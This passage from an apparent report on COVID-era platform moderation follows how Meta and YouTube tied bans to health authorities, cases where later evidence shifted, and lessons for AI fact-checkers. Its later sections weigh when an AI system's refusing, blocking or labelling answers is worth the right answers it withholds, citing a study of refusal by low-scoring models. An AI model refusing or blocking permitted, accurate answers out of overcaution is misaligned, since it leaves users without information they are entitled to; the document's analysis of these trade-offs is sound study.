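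Meta trained software in 19 languages to find posts that matched the list, and human moderators handled some of the results. Their guidelines allowed jokes, political opinions, personal experiences and questions, so a user could ask "Do vaccines cause autism?" but could not state that they do.

Posts that matched no listed claim could go to outside fact-checkers, who rated them "false", "altered", "partly false" or "missing context". Facebook then labeled these posts and showed them to fewer people. The fact-checkers never reviewed most of the posts in their queue.

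Meta also reduced the reach of some vaccine posts that broke no rule, because health experts had advised that such posts could make people hesitant to get vaccinated. These included shocking stories about "potentially true events that raise safety concerns", so even a true post could be shown to fewer people.

Between March 2020 and July 2022, Meta removed 27 million pieces of content as COVID-19 misinformation and restored 1.3 million of them (4.8%) on appeal. The precision of the removals would be about 95% if appeals had caught every mistake, but they can't have, because Meta reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity. Meta also had no procedure for challenging a claim's inclusion on its list of banned claims, so a user could hardly win an appeal by arguing that a banned claim was true. The 95% is therefore at best an estimate of how well Meta matched posts to its list.

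### YouTube's rules

YouTube tied its rules to official positions even more explicitly. Susan Wojcicki, then its chief executive, told CNN that anything "that would go against World Health Organization recommendations" would violate its policy, according to the fact-checking site Gigafact. YouTube had removed roughly 200,000 videos by October 2020, when it extended its rules to cover claims about COVID-19 vaccines, according to staff testimony in Raskin (2025), a letter to YouTube from the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee. In 2021 YouTube put the total at more than a million, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC, 2023).

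The Federalist's *Google-Owned YouTube Threatens To Ban Users Who Question Mask Effectiveness* (2021), an article on a conservative website, quotes YouTube's list of banned claims as it stood that December. YouTube banned claims that masks "do not play a role" in preventing COVID-19, that they cause lung cancer or brain damage, and that wearing one gives you the disease. It also banned claims that an approved COVID-19 vaccine causes death, infertility or autism, and recommendations of ivermectin or hydroxychloroquine as treatments. YouTube removed channels that received three strikes within 90 days. A video that broke a rule could stay up if it added context, such as the opposing view of a health authority.

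The policy has changed a good deal since then.

| | December 2021 | About December 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose guidance counts | Local health authorities and the WHO | Local health authorities and the WHO | Local health authorities |
| "Masks do not help prevent COVID-19" | Banned | Not listed | Not listed |
| Recommending ivermectin for COVID-19 | Banned | Banned | Not listed |
| "Vaccines do not reduce the risk of catching a disease" | Banned | Banned | Not listed |
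| "Vaccines contain tracking devices" | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The middle column comes from an earlier version of YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy*. Its date is approximate because archived copies have conflicting dates, from December 2024 to September 2025. This version still contains many COVID-19 rules, so it probably predates YouTube's decision to retire them in late 2024. YouTube removed the WHO from the policy at some point between that version and July 2026. In the July 2026 version, YouTube attributes the end of the COVID-19 rules to the "reduced burden of disease" but gives no reason for leaving out the WHO.

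Without the WHO, the rules depend entirely on each country's own health authorities. YouTube still lists the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism as an example of one that contradicts those authorities, although the CDC no longer plainly denies a link.

In both texts, YouTube warns that there may be a delay between new guidance and changes to the policy, so some entries may be out of date. During a delay, a creator could break the rules by repeating an authority's current advice.

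YouTube dropped its rules gradually. In *YouTube edits COVID-19 misinformation policy, removes forbidden Covid claims*, an undated article on another conservative site, Jaeger compared two versions of the policy and found that the sections on masks and social distancing were gone. In August 2023, YouTube (2023) announced that it would merge dozens of medical rules into three groups, on prevention, treatment and denial, and extend them to false cancer cures. It also promised exceptions for public hearings, candidates' campaign remarks and discussions of particular medical studies.

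YouTube also loosened its enforcement. From mid-December 2024, it told moderators to leave up videos in the public interest if no more than half of the content broke the rules, up from a quarter. *YouTube allegedly allows more harmful misinformation amid internal policy shift* (Fielding, 2025) describes the change, which The New York Times found in training materials. Since the change, the published list has been a poorer guide to what YouTube removes.

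### Eight cases

The table gives eight claims with the official position at the time and what happened next.

| Claim | Official position at the time | What the platform did | Later evidence | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking bleach cures COVID-19 | WHO: false and dangerous | Facebook removed the claim from January 2020 | False | None needed |
| COVID-19 vaccines contain microchips | Regulators: no such ingredient | Facebook and YouTube removed the claim | False | None needed |
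| The virus is airborne | WHO, March 2020: it is not | YouTube banned contradicting the WHO on transmission | Supported | 13 months, for the WHO's own advice |
| The vaccines do not stop infection or transmission | CDC, August 2021: they lower the risk, but vaccinated people can spread the Delta variant | Twitter banned the writer Alex Berenson | Supported, if "stop" means "stop completely" | 10 months |
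| The virus is man-made | WHO, February 2021: still investigating its origin | Facebook removed the claim | Open | 107 days |
| Most ordinary masks do not work | CDC, August 2021: wear a mask indoors where the virus is spreading | YouTube suspended Senator Rand Paul for a week | Open | Between 4 and about 40 months |
| People at low risk should live normally and build up immunity | WHO, October 2020: unethical | Facebook took down the Great Barrington Declaration's page | Open, and partly a question of values | About a week |
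| A contractor mishandled part of Pfizer's vaccine trial | US regulators: the vaccine is safe and effective | A fact-checker labelled the BMJ's report "missing context" | Nobody has refuted the report | The fact-checker stood by the label |

### Where the rules were right

Facebook announced its policy on 30 January 2020 and gave drinking bleach as its example of a false cure. Bleach burns the throat and stomach and does nothing against a virus in the lungs, and no later study has contradicted this. Researchers attributed about 800 deaths in the first months of 2020 to another false belief, that drinking strong alcohol would prevent or cure the disease. Many of the victims were Iranians who drank methanol, which is poisonous.

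The claim that the vaccines contained microchips was just as baseless, but in a YouGov poll in July 2021, a fifth of American adults thought it definitely or probably true that the government was using the vaccines to microchip people. Manufacturers publish the ingredients, and a device that could report someone's location would need a battery and an aerial too big to fit through a vaccine needle. Facebook and YouTube also banned claims that 5G phone networks cause COVID-19. People in Britain who believed the 5G claim set fire to dozens of phone masts.

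YouTube was right to ban the claim that masks cut the wearer's oxygen to dangerous levels, since surgeons wear them for hours without harm. But YouTube missed videos making this sort of claim, so its enforcement had poor recall. Media Matters found some with over 200,000 views between them. In several, an activist falsely said the US workplace safety agency had announced that masks lower oxygen levels.

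Hydroxychloroquine is a less clear-cut example. In a large British trial, 27% of hospital patients who took the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those who did not, so it was clearly not a cure. In January 2021 the Oversight Board told Facebook to restore a French post that called the drug, combined with an antibiotic, a cure. The board did not think the claim was true, but it said Facebook had not shown how the post would cause imminent harm, because French patients couldn't get the drugs without a prescription. Facebook restored the post but kept its rule against such claims, because health authorities had advised that people who believe in a cure take fewer precautions. The two sides agreed on the facts but disagreed about how directly a falsehood must lead to harm before a platform removes it.

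### Claims that later evidence supported

On 28 March 2020 the WHO posted that COVID-19 "is NOT airborne" and described claims to the contrary as misinformation. It held that the virus travelled mainly in droplets that soon fall to the ground, so it recommended keeping a distance and washing hands. In July, 239 scientists urged health authorities to recognise that the virus also spreads in much finer particles that stay in the air. The WHO conceded this was possible in crowded indoor spaces, but its public advice did not plainly describe airborne spread until the end of April 2021. Soumya Swaminathan, its chief scientist during the pandemic, later said the WHO should have done so much earlier.

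In April 2020, YouTube's rules forbade contradicting the WHO on transmission, which ruled out saying that the virus was airborne. Neither YouTube nor Facebook has published its removals claim by claim, so outsiders can't tell how often they removed the claim that the virus was airborne. Such removals may have been rare, since Meta writes that experts had told it in early 2020 that the disease was airborne, though it wrote this two years later and may have had the benefit of hindsight. By June 2022, Meta's list banned the claim that the virus cannot travel through the air, so a moderator applying it would have had to remove the WHO's 2020 post denying airborne transmission.

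Official advice on vaccines and transmission changed faster. In March 2021 the CDC's director said on television that vaccinated people do not carry the virus, and the agency softened the claim within days. On 27 July, after Delta outbreaks among vaccinated people, the CDC advised them to wear masks indoors again because they could still infect others.

A month later Alex Berenson, a former New York Times reporter and persistent critic of the vaccines, tweeted that the vaccine "doesn't stop infection. Or transmission." He added that it was at best a treatment of limited use with terrible side effects. Twitter banned him permanently, but reinstated him in July 2022 as part of a legal settlement and acknowledged that his tweets should not have led to the suspension.

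A moderator had to give one verdict on Berenson's tweet, which was partly true, partly ambiguous and partly false. If he meant that vaccinated people could still catch and spread the virus, the CDC had already said so. He was wrong if he meant that vaccination made no difference, because in English households in early 2021, vaccinated people who caught the virus were 40 to 50% less likely to pass it on than unvaccinated people. The effect was smaller with Delta and faded within months. He also grossly exaggerated the side effects.

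YouTube banned some claims that understated the protection vaccines give and some that overstated it. According to Jaeger, it once banned the claim that COVID-19 vaccines "do not reduce risk of contracting COVID-19", then narrowed the rule to serious illness and death. But a general rule on all vaccines kept the broader ban in place until after 2024. YouTube's policy from around that time also banned claims that any vaccine guarantees protection against COVID-19. In July 2021, President Biden told a televised town hall that vaccinated people would not get the disease. Read literally, the later rule would have covered his statement, although YouTube would surely have kept the video up for its news value.

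### Claims that are still open

On 8 February 2021, Facebook extended its list of banned claims after consulting the WHO and others. KQED's *Facebook Widens Ban on COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation in Push to Boost Confidence* reports that the additions included the claim that the virus was man-made or manufactured. WHO investigators were in Wuhan that day and had not yet announced their findings. The next day they called a laboratory leak extremely unlikely, but in March the WHO's director-general said the question needed further study. In May, 18 scientists writing in *Science* called for a proper investigation.

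Facebook lifted the ban on 26 May. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a post that the company kept updating, attributes the decision to "ongoing investigations" and advice from public health experts. The Express Tribune's *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021) notes that the decision came as Biden announced that he had ordered a review of the virus's origin. No decisive evidence had appeared in the 107 days between Facebook's announcements of the ban and its reversal, but prominent people now treated the question as open.

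The origin of the virus is still disputed. By 2025 three US agencies, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA, leaned towards a laboratory-related origin, two of them with low confidence, while others leaned towards an animal source. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group reported that most of the published evidence supported an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak without data that China had not shared. Facebook had banned the claim that the virus was man-made, which is narrower than the claim that it leaked, since a natural virus can escape from a laboratory. Most US agencies doubted that anyone had engineered the virus.

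Meta's rule against claims that the virus was man-made was a mistake, even if the virus came from a market. Meta's own policy required an authority to judge that the claim was false and that it could contribute to imminent physical harm. Nobody could yet know that it was false, and whether the virus was man-made has no bearing on how to avoid catching it. The best argument for the rule is that such claims encouraged hostility towards Asians, which was a real problem, but Meta could have acted against hostile posts without settling the virus's origin.

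The authorities contradicted each other, as well as themselves, on masks. The CDC recommended cloth face coverings for the public on 3 April 2020, while the WHO advised against masks for most healthy people until 5 June. YouTube treated both as authorities, so for those nine weeks an American who urged everyone to wear a mask agreed with the CDC but contradicted the WHO.

In August 2021, YouTube suspended Rand Paul, a Republican senator and eye doctor, for a video in which he said that most masks sold over the counter don't work. The best trial, in Bangladeshi villages, found that promoting surgical masks reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 11%, but found no clear effect for cloth masks. In January 2022, the CDC advised that loosely woven cloth masks give the least protection. A 2023 Cochrane review pooled the trials and found that wearing masks in the community made little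 or no difference. Cochrane's editor-in-chief then warned that the results were inconclusive and did not show that masks don't work. Paul's claim was too broad, but his doubts about cloth masks were reasonable.

The Great Barrington Declaration was more a proposal than a factual claim. In October 2020 three epidemiologists and health researchers, Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, argued that lockdowns were doing great harm. They wanted people at low risk to live normally and build up immunity through infection, while society protected the old and the sick. The WHO's director-general called it unethical to let a dangerous virus spread for this purpose. Thousands of scientists signed a rival statement arguing that nobody could shield the vulnerable from a virus circulating freely around them.

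Facebook took down the declaration's page in February 2021 and restored it about a week later. That April, YouTube removed a recording of a discussion between the three authors and Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, because speakers had contradicted health authorities on masks. Some of the discussion was about masks for children, on which health authorities themselves disagreed. The CDC recommended them from age two, but the WHO advised against requiring them for children under six. Internal records released in 2022 showed that Twitter had also put Bhattacharya on a list that kept his tweets from trending.

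Later evidence doesn't settle the argument. Children lost a lot of learning while schools were closed, as the three had warned. But vaccination began only two months after they published, so many people who caught the virus that winter would have been much safer if they had avoided it a little longer. No country tried their plan in full. Weighing children's schooling against the risk to old people is also a value judgement, which no health authority can certify as true.

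The Oversight Board reached a similar view in a Brazilian case in August 2021. It agreed with Facebook's decision to leave up a medical council's post calling lockdowns ineffective. The board noted that health authorities did not recommend lockdowns unconditionally and that the post supported other precautions. It suggested sending such posts to fact-checkers, which can reduce their reach without removing them.

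### An accurate report judged misleading

In November 2021 the BMJ, a leading medical journal, published an investigation of Ventavia, a contractor on Pfizer's vaccine trial. Brook Jackson, a former regional director at Ventavia, alleged that the company had falsified data, employed poorly trained vaccinators and been slow to follow up side effects. She gave the journal internal documents, photographs and recordings. Ventavia had handled about 1,000 of the trial's 44,000 participants.

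Facebook soon warned readers who tried to share the BMJ's report. Lead Stories, an American company that checked facts for Facebook, had rated it "missing context". The Lead Stories article objected that the headline oversold the problems, that the problems did not disqualify the trial's results, and that opponents of vaccination were using the report, but it did not identify a factual error. The BMJ's editors wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that called the fact-check "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible". Facebook referred them back to Lead Stories, which stood by its rating.

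Lead Stories had a point about context. Problems at three of the trial's 153 sites could hardly overturn its result, and experience with millions of people has since confirmed that the vaccine prevents severe disease. But readers of a medical journal can understand that a contractor may do shoddy work in a trial that reaches the right conclusion. Meta also reduced the reach of COVID-19 posts rated "missing context", though it normally left posts with that rating alone.

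This mistake is harder to correct than a wrongly banned claim. Facebook could delete "man-made" from its list once experts had doubts. Here the fact-checker had judged the impression that a report would leave, so there was no wrong entry to delete, and new evidence was unlikely to change the judgement. Facebook also offered no independent appeal, since the fact-checker who had applied a label could review the complaint about it.

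### The Oversight Board's opinion

In July 2022 Meta asked the Oversight Board whether to keep removing COVID-19 misinformation or switch to milder measures such as labels. Clegg (2022), in *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies*, explained that vaccines and reliable information had become much easier to find. This was true at least in richer countries. Meta told the board that 80% of people in high-income countries had received a vaccine dose, compared with 13% in low-income countries.

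The board answered in April 2023 that Meta should continue for as long as the WHO's global emergency lasted. It would have preferred to consider different rules for different regions, but Meta insisted it could not run them. The opinion was a compromise, and the board warned that it may not represent every member's view. Members were reluctant to relax a worldwide rule while people in poor countries still had few vaccines and weak health services.

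The board's criticism of how Meta maintained the list is more useful to anyone building a checker. Meta had changed at least two entries, on the virus's origin and its death rate, when the facts changed. But it had never asked the health authorities again whether they still considered the other claims false and dangerous. The board wanted regular reviews, perhaps every three or six months, in which scientists who disagreed could be heard. It asked Meta to define "false" as false on the best evidence available at the last review. It also asked for a public log of changes, because users couldn't see when Meta had added, edited or dropped a claim. It recommended that appeals against a fact-check go to a different fact-checker.

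The WHO ended the emergency on 5 May 2023, about two weeks after the opinion appeared. In June Meta announced that its COVID-19 rules would apply only in countries that still had their own emergency declaration. In *Health experts worry as Meta rolls back some COVID misinformation policies*, Kekatos (2023) reported for ABC News that public health experts feared a new wave of falsehoods about the virus and the vaccines. Twitter had already stopped enforcing its rules in November 2022, a few weeks after Elon Musk bought it.

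### The courts

Many of those affected blamed the government. In 2022 Missouri and Louisiana sued the Biden administration for pressing platforms to suppress lawful speech, and Bhattacharya and Kulldorff joined them. A federal judge in Louisiana ruled for them in July 2023 and barred many officials from urging platforms to remove posts. An appeals court narrowed his order, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Murthy v. Missouri*.

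In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out the order by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case. They had not shown that particular officials had caused particular restrictions on their posts, or were likely to do so again. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun doing so before many of their contacts with officials. The three dissenters thought that at least one plaintiff had standing and that the pressure on Facebook was unconstitutional. The majority did not decide whether officials had broken the law. In another case a few weeks earlier, the court had unanimously confirmed that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into punishing speech.

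The case went back to Louisiana, where in November 2024 the judge let the plaintiffs look for more evidence. That month an appeals court found that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had brought a similar case, lacked standing too. Kennedy had also sued Google in 2023 over YouTube's removal of his videos, and a judge refused to order the company to restore them. On his first day in office, President Trump ordered federal officials not to take part in unconstitutional censorship. Within months, two of the people who had sued joined his administration, Kennedy as health secretary and Bhattacharya as head of the National Institutes of Health.

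### What the companies said afterwards

In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that Biden officials had repeatedly pressured Meta to remove COVID-19 content, including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong but accepted that Meta had made the decisions itself. In January 2025 he announced that Meta would end its US fact-checking programme, which he accused of political bias, and have users write and rate notes on misleading posts instead. The programme, which had led to the BMJ's label, closed that April, though Meta's fact-checking continued in other countries.

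Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube, followed in September 2025 with a letter to the same committee. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the company wrote that it had relied on health authorities with good intentions but had recognised that this "should never come at the expense of public debate". CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation* reports that Alphabet also accused senior Biden officials of "repeated and sustained outreach" about videos that did not break YouTube's rules.

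The Washington Times (2025) took this to mean that the government had forced YouTube to remove content. Raskin replied that the committee had interviewed 20 Alphabet employees, who faced legal penalties for false statements, and none had described coercion. He suspected that the company was trying to please Trump. YouTube settled Trump's lawsuit over his suspended account for $24.5 million within days of the letter.

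Both accounts are partisan, and they conflict less than they seem to. Officials can press a company hard without its product managers noticing, and several of the answers Raskin quotes are "not that I can recall". But pressure from the Biden administration cannot explain where the rules came from, because YouTube chose its ground truth while Trump was president. It began removing videos in February 2020 and added its vaccine rules that October. By Alphabet's own account, the Biden administration's outreach concerned videos that the rules allowed.

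The letter also offered a chance to return to creators whose channels YouTube had closed for repeated violations of COVID-19 and election rules that no longer exist. The offer does not depend on whether their claims were correct, so a doctor who lost a channel for doubting cloth masks can apply on the same terms as someone who told viewers that the virus did not exist.

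## What follows a flag, and what it does to dissent

Suppose a model's answer includes the claim that vitamin D slightly lowers the risk of respiratory infections, and a checker flags it. The system can refuse to answer, rewrite the answer to match the knowledge base, show it with a label such as "not supported by our medical database", or explain that trials have not settled the question. The right response depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Explaining the dispute suits the vitamin D claim, but it would be reckless if the model had given a wrong dose.

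### When blocking pays

Let C1 be the cost of blocking a true statement, C2 the cost of letting a false one through, and p the probability that a flagged statement is false. Blocking does harm only if the statement is true, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Letting it through does harm only if it is false, so the expected cost is p × C2. Blocking is cheaper when

p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

Patients who take methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis take it once a week, and some who took it daily by mistake have died. Suppose a checker with a knowledge base of doses flags a model's instructions for the drug. Letting wrong instructions through could kill the patient, which is far worse than making her call a pharmacist because correct ones were blocked.

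Suppose the model writes that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a laboratory. If the statement is true, blocking it hides a reason for stricter laboratory rules, and people will trust the developer less once they find out. Letting it through if it is false may increase hostility towards virologists and Chinese people, but it won't affect anyone's choice of medicine.

The table uses invented numbers for both cases. The 8% is the precision calculated earlier for Alber and colleagues' program in ordinary use, and the 50% represents the disagreement over the virus's origin.

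| | Methotrexate dose | Laboratory origin |
|---|---|---|
| C1, cost of blocking a true statement | 1 | 3 |
| C2, cost of letting a false one through | 99 | 1 |
| Threshold, C1 ÷ (C1 + C2) | 1% | 75% |
| p, probability that the statement is false | 8% | 50% |
| Expected cost of blocking | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Expected cost of letting it through | 7.92 | 0.50 |
| Cheaper choice | Block | Let through |

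Blocking the methotrexate statement would still be better than allowing it even if C2 were only 20, because the threshold would be about 5%. The decision about the virus is fragile, because at 50% it depends only on which mistake is worse, and people disagree about that. It also changes with the curator's confidence. A curator who weighed the two mistakes the same way but was 90% sure that the virus came from an animal would block the statement, so overconfidence among curators leads to more blocking of disputed claims.

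Blocking medical instructions can also do harm. Someone whose friend has overdosed on an opioid needs to know right away how to use naloxone, the antidote, and a refusal could be as deadly as an error. Developers have a reason to underestimate C1, because a harmful answer can lead to headlines and lawsuits, while hardly anyone hears about a true answer that a user never got.

Labelling a statement falls between blocking it and letting it through. Suppose a label lowers readers' belief by the same share whether the statement is true or false, and that losses are proportional to belief. The expected loss from labelling is then a weighted average of the losses from blocking and from letting through, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. For methotrexate, a label that cut belief by 28% would give an expected loss of about 6.0, which is much worse than blocking. For the virus, the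 expected loss would be 0.78, which is worse than doing nothing. A label is the best choice only if it lowers belief in false statements by a larger share than in true ones.

### Refusing or revising low-scoring answers

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o decline the exam questions on which its answers had the lowest FAITH scores. They also tried having it rewrite those answers using relevant facts retrieved from the graph. Both methods raised the share of right answers and the factuality scores of the model's explanations. Refusing on the basis of FAITH scores also worked better than refusing when the model itself was uncertain. Zhou and colleagues add that retrieving facts only for suspect answers takes fewer resources than retrieving them for every question.

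The higher factuality scores are weak evidence, because FAITH produced them. If a system drops the answers with the lowest scores, the average score of the rest goes up regardless of their content. An answer based on facts from the graph will also tend to score well against the same graph. The exam results are more convincing because the answer key didn't come from FAITH.

They still leave out the harm refusing does by withholding right answers. Suppose a model would get 85 of 100 questions right and refuses 50 of them. Even if all 15 of its wrong answers are among the 50, it withholds 35 right ones. Refusing is then worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a missing right one (35 ÷ 15). That is plausible for a question about a drug's dose, but less so for a question from a student revising anatomy.

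### What labels do to belief

*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Some participants saw warning labels on most of the false news posts, and others saw none. The labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. This is good evidence that accurate labels work, even on sceptics. But the labels were on false posts, so a developer can't learn from these results what happens when a label is wrong.

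In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw fact-checks by people. ChatGPT identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but only three of the 20 true ones. It labelled four true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13.

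The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points, while ChatGPT's made no significant difference. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by almost 13 points, and belief in false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.

A newer model did much better. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans rate their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, discuss each one with a chatbot, and rate it again. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.1, could search the web, and gave the right verdict on 80 to 91% of headlines. The researchers made one chatbot lean left and the other right, but this had little effect on how far people followed them. The figures show the average change in trust in the two experiments.

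| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 and +1.09 | −0.78 and −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 and −1.02 | +0.45 and +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 and +0.19 | −0.49 and −0.66 |

Chatbots can help people judge the news if they are usually right. But when a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell at least as much as when it correctly called a false one false. Researchers call this the tainted truth effect. The chatbots gave reasons and cited sources, but this evidently didn't protect people from the wrong verdicts. Under the cost rule, such a verdict acts like a partial block, and it is only as reliable as the checker.

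The high accuracy may not carry over to new claims. He and colleagues took the false headlines from fact-checking sites such as Snopes, and told the chatbots to cite such sites where possible. The chatbots could often look up the answer, which they couldn't have done for a claim nobody had checked yet. People may also have changed their ratings partly because they had just used a fact-checker and thought they were expected to.

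Designers who want to replace "false" with a milder label such as "not established" should test the wording on users, because a cautious label may not be neutral. Doubt from ChatGPT raised belief in false headlines in the earlier experiment, while "unverifiable" lowered trust in them in the later one. The effect of "unverifiable" on true headlines changed direction between the two newer experiments. Leaving statements unlabelled can also mislead, because people may assume a false post without a warning is true when other posts have warnings.

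Conversation can change beliefs that are held more firmly than trust in a headline. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that counterarguments from an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 11 points, even among people with fairly low trust in AI. This suggests that people were responding more to the arguments than to the machine's authority. Explaining a verdict is more respectful than just announcing it, but the explanation still has to be right. A preliminary study cited by He and colleagues found that language models were as good at increasing belief in conspiracy theories as at reducing it. According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), conversations with AI lower belief in the falsehoods discussed but leave people no better in the long run at spotting new ones.

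### Notes written by users

On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers can propose corrections to posts through a system called Community Notes. X shows a note only if other volunteers who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, and no health agency decides what is true.

These notes can be very accurate. *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, an article from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, describes a 2024 study in *JAMA*. The researchers, who included a virologist and an infectious disease doctor, checked a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines. They judged 97% accurate and found that 49% cited highly credible sources, such as peer-reviewed studies. They did not measure whether the notes changed anyone's beliefs.

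But most proposed notes never appear. In *Better with Experience*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 48,295 notes on health posts and found that raters had reached a verdict on only 13%. About 10% had been rated helpful, which is required for a note to be shown. Requiring agreement across political lines protects dissenters from a hostile majority, but it also leaves many falsehoods uncorrected.

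The notes that do appear tend to be late. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) compared posts that received a note with similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. A note cut later reposts by 46%, but reposts over the post's lifetime by only 12%. These figures imply that about three quarters of the reposts came before the note. Other research is less consistent. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes a team that first estimated a 61% reduction in the spread of misleading posts and later found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

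*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared about 29,000 posts that had a visible note with a similar number whose notes had stayed hidden. Users who had been publicly corrected later posted misleading content about as often as the others. This is mildly reassuring about dissent, since being corrected doesn't appear to frighten people into silence.

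Language models could make notes faster and more common. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, had a model publish 1,614 notes, clearly marked as AI-written, on X over three months. Raters on the left, centre and right all found them more helpful on average than human notes, and the model did particularly well on health. Yet X showed only 13% of the model's notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had reported it, so their notes often came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the model's notes scored slightly higher.

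Fu and colleagues built a system that drafts a health note in under two minutes. Their automated judge, GPT-4.1, rated the system's notes above human ones in 90% of cases, and it usually agreed with people who compared the notes blind. But these comparisons measure helpfulness rather than truth, so a clear, neutral note that repeats an outdated guideline might well get high ratings from both the judge and people.

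### True stories that mislead

Removing falsehoods may do less good than it seems, because people can get a false impression from true statements. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* describes a study by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, published in *Science* in 2024. They measured how 130 vaccine headlines affected people's intention to get vaccinated, and used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that Americans saw on Facebook in early 2021.

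Links that fact-checkers had flagged lowered the intention to get vaccinated more per view than unflagged links did, but they made up only 0.3% of views. The study estimated that flagged links lowered this intention by 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccines lowered it by 2.28 points, 46 times as much. More than 50 million people saw the headline of one such unflagged story, in the *Chicago Tribune*, about a healthy doctor who had died two weeks after his vaccination.

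These are predictions about intentions, not counts of people who refused a vaccine. Fact-checking may also have kept views of flagged links low, a benefit that wouldn't appear in the comparison. Still, the gap is so large that better detection of false statements alone would probably have changed little.

The *Tribune*'s headline was true, so a checker that compared it with a knowledge base would have had no reason to flag it. But readers also needed to know that when millions of people are vaccinated, some will die within two weeks by coincidence, and that one death can't show whether the vaccine was responsible. A chatbot can mislead in the same way by listing accurate reports of deaths without saying how many would be expected anyway. It is better to add that number than to block the reports, because rare side effects first come to light through individual cases.

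### Did moderation silence sound dissent?

Critics of pandemic moderation often cite *Censorship and Suppression of Covid-19 Heterodoxy* (Shir-Raz, Elisha and colleagues, 2022), a study based on interviews with 13 doctors and scientists from seven countries. All had challenged official positions on COVID-19, and most were well established in their fields. They described losing videos and social media accounts, being called "anti-vaxxers" in the press, and having papers rejected without review. Some had lost jobs or faced investigations of their medical licences. One had kept his name off a paper because he felt threatened.

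The interviews show that some accomplished people suffered serious harm for their views, but not how common this was. Shir-Raz and colleagues searched Google for known critics of pandemic policy and then asked for introductions to others. They had no comparison group, did not assess whether the interviewees' medical claims were right, and acknowledge that the findings rest on subjective accounts. One interviewee gave many of the most serious examples, including a million-dollar lawsuit, lost professorships and a withdrawn paper. Employers, journals and medical boards caused much of the harm, so platforms' rules don't account for all of it.

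All 13 said they had fought back. As Shir-Raz and colleagues point out, their method was unlikely to find anyone who had gone quiet at the first sign of trouble. The sample therefore leaves out the people who would show whether moderation led to self-censorship.

Other studies show that public attacks can change what scientists do. Joanna Kempner (2008) surveyed American researchers whose grants on subjects such as sexual behaviour and drug use had been attacked in Congress. About half said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and about a quarter had dropped controversial topics. About a tenth said the attacks had strengthened their commitment. These researchers feared for their funding, and a warning label on a post is a much smaller threat, so it would be wrong to apply Kempner's percentages to social media.

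There is also no good estimate of how much of the removed content was sound. The closest is the Oversight Board's count of items that Meta restored, but it covers only successful appeals. A restored post may have been a joke or a false claim that wasn't on the list, and a true post stayed down if its author never appealed. For a real estimate, reviewers would have to judge a random sample of removed posts twice, first on the evidence available at the time and then on what is known now. Meta removed 27 million items, so even a 1% error rate would mean that 270,000 of them were sound.

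### Mill and his critics

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic case against silencing an opinion. The opinion may be true, and anyone who suppresses it assumes that they can't be wrong. If it is partly true, it may supply what the accepted view lacks. Even if it is wholly false, people who never have to answer it will hold the accepted view as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it.

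Mill knew that people have to act on beliefs that may be wrong. He argued that we can rely on a belief when others have been free to attack it and have failed. The entry that aspirin can cause bleeding deserves trust because researchers have been free to show otherwise and haven't. If checkers suppressed every challenge to an entry, its survival would no longer be evidence for it.

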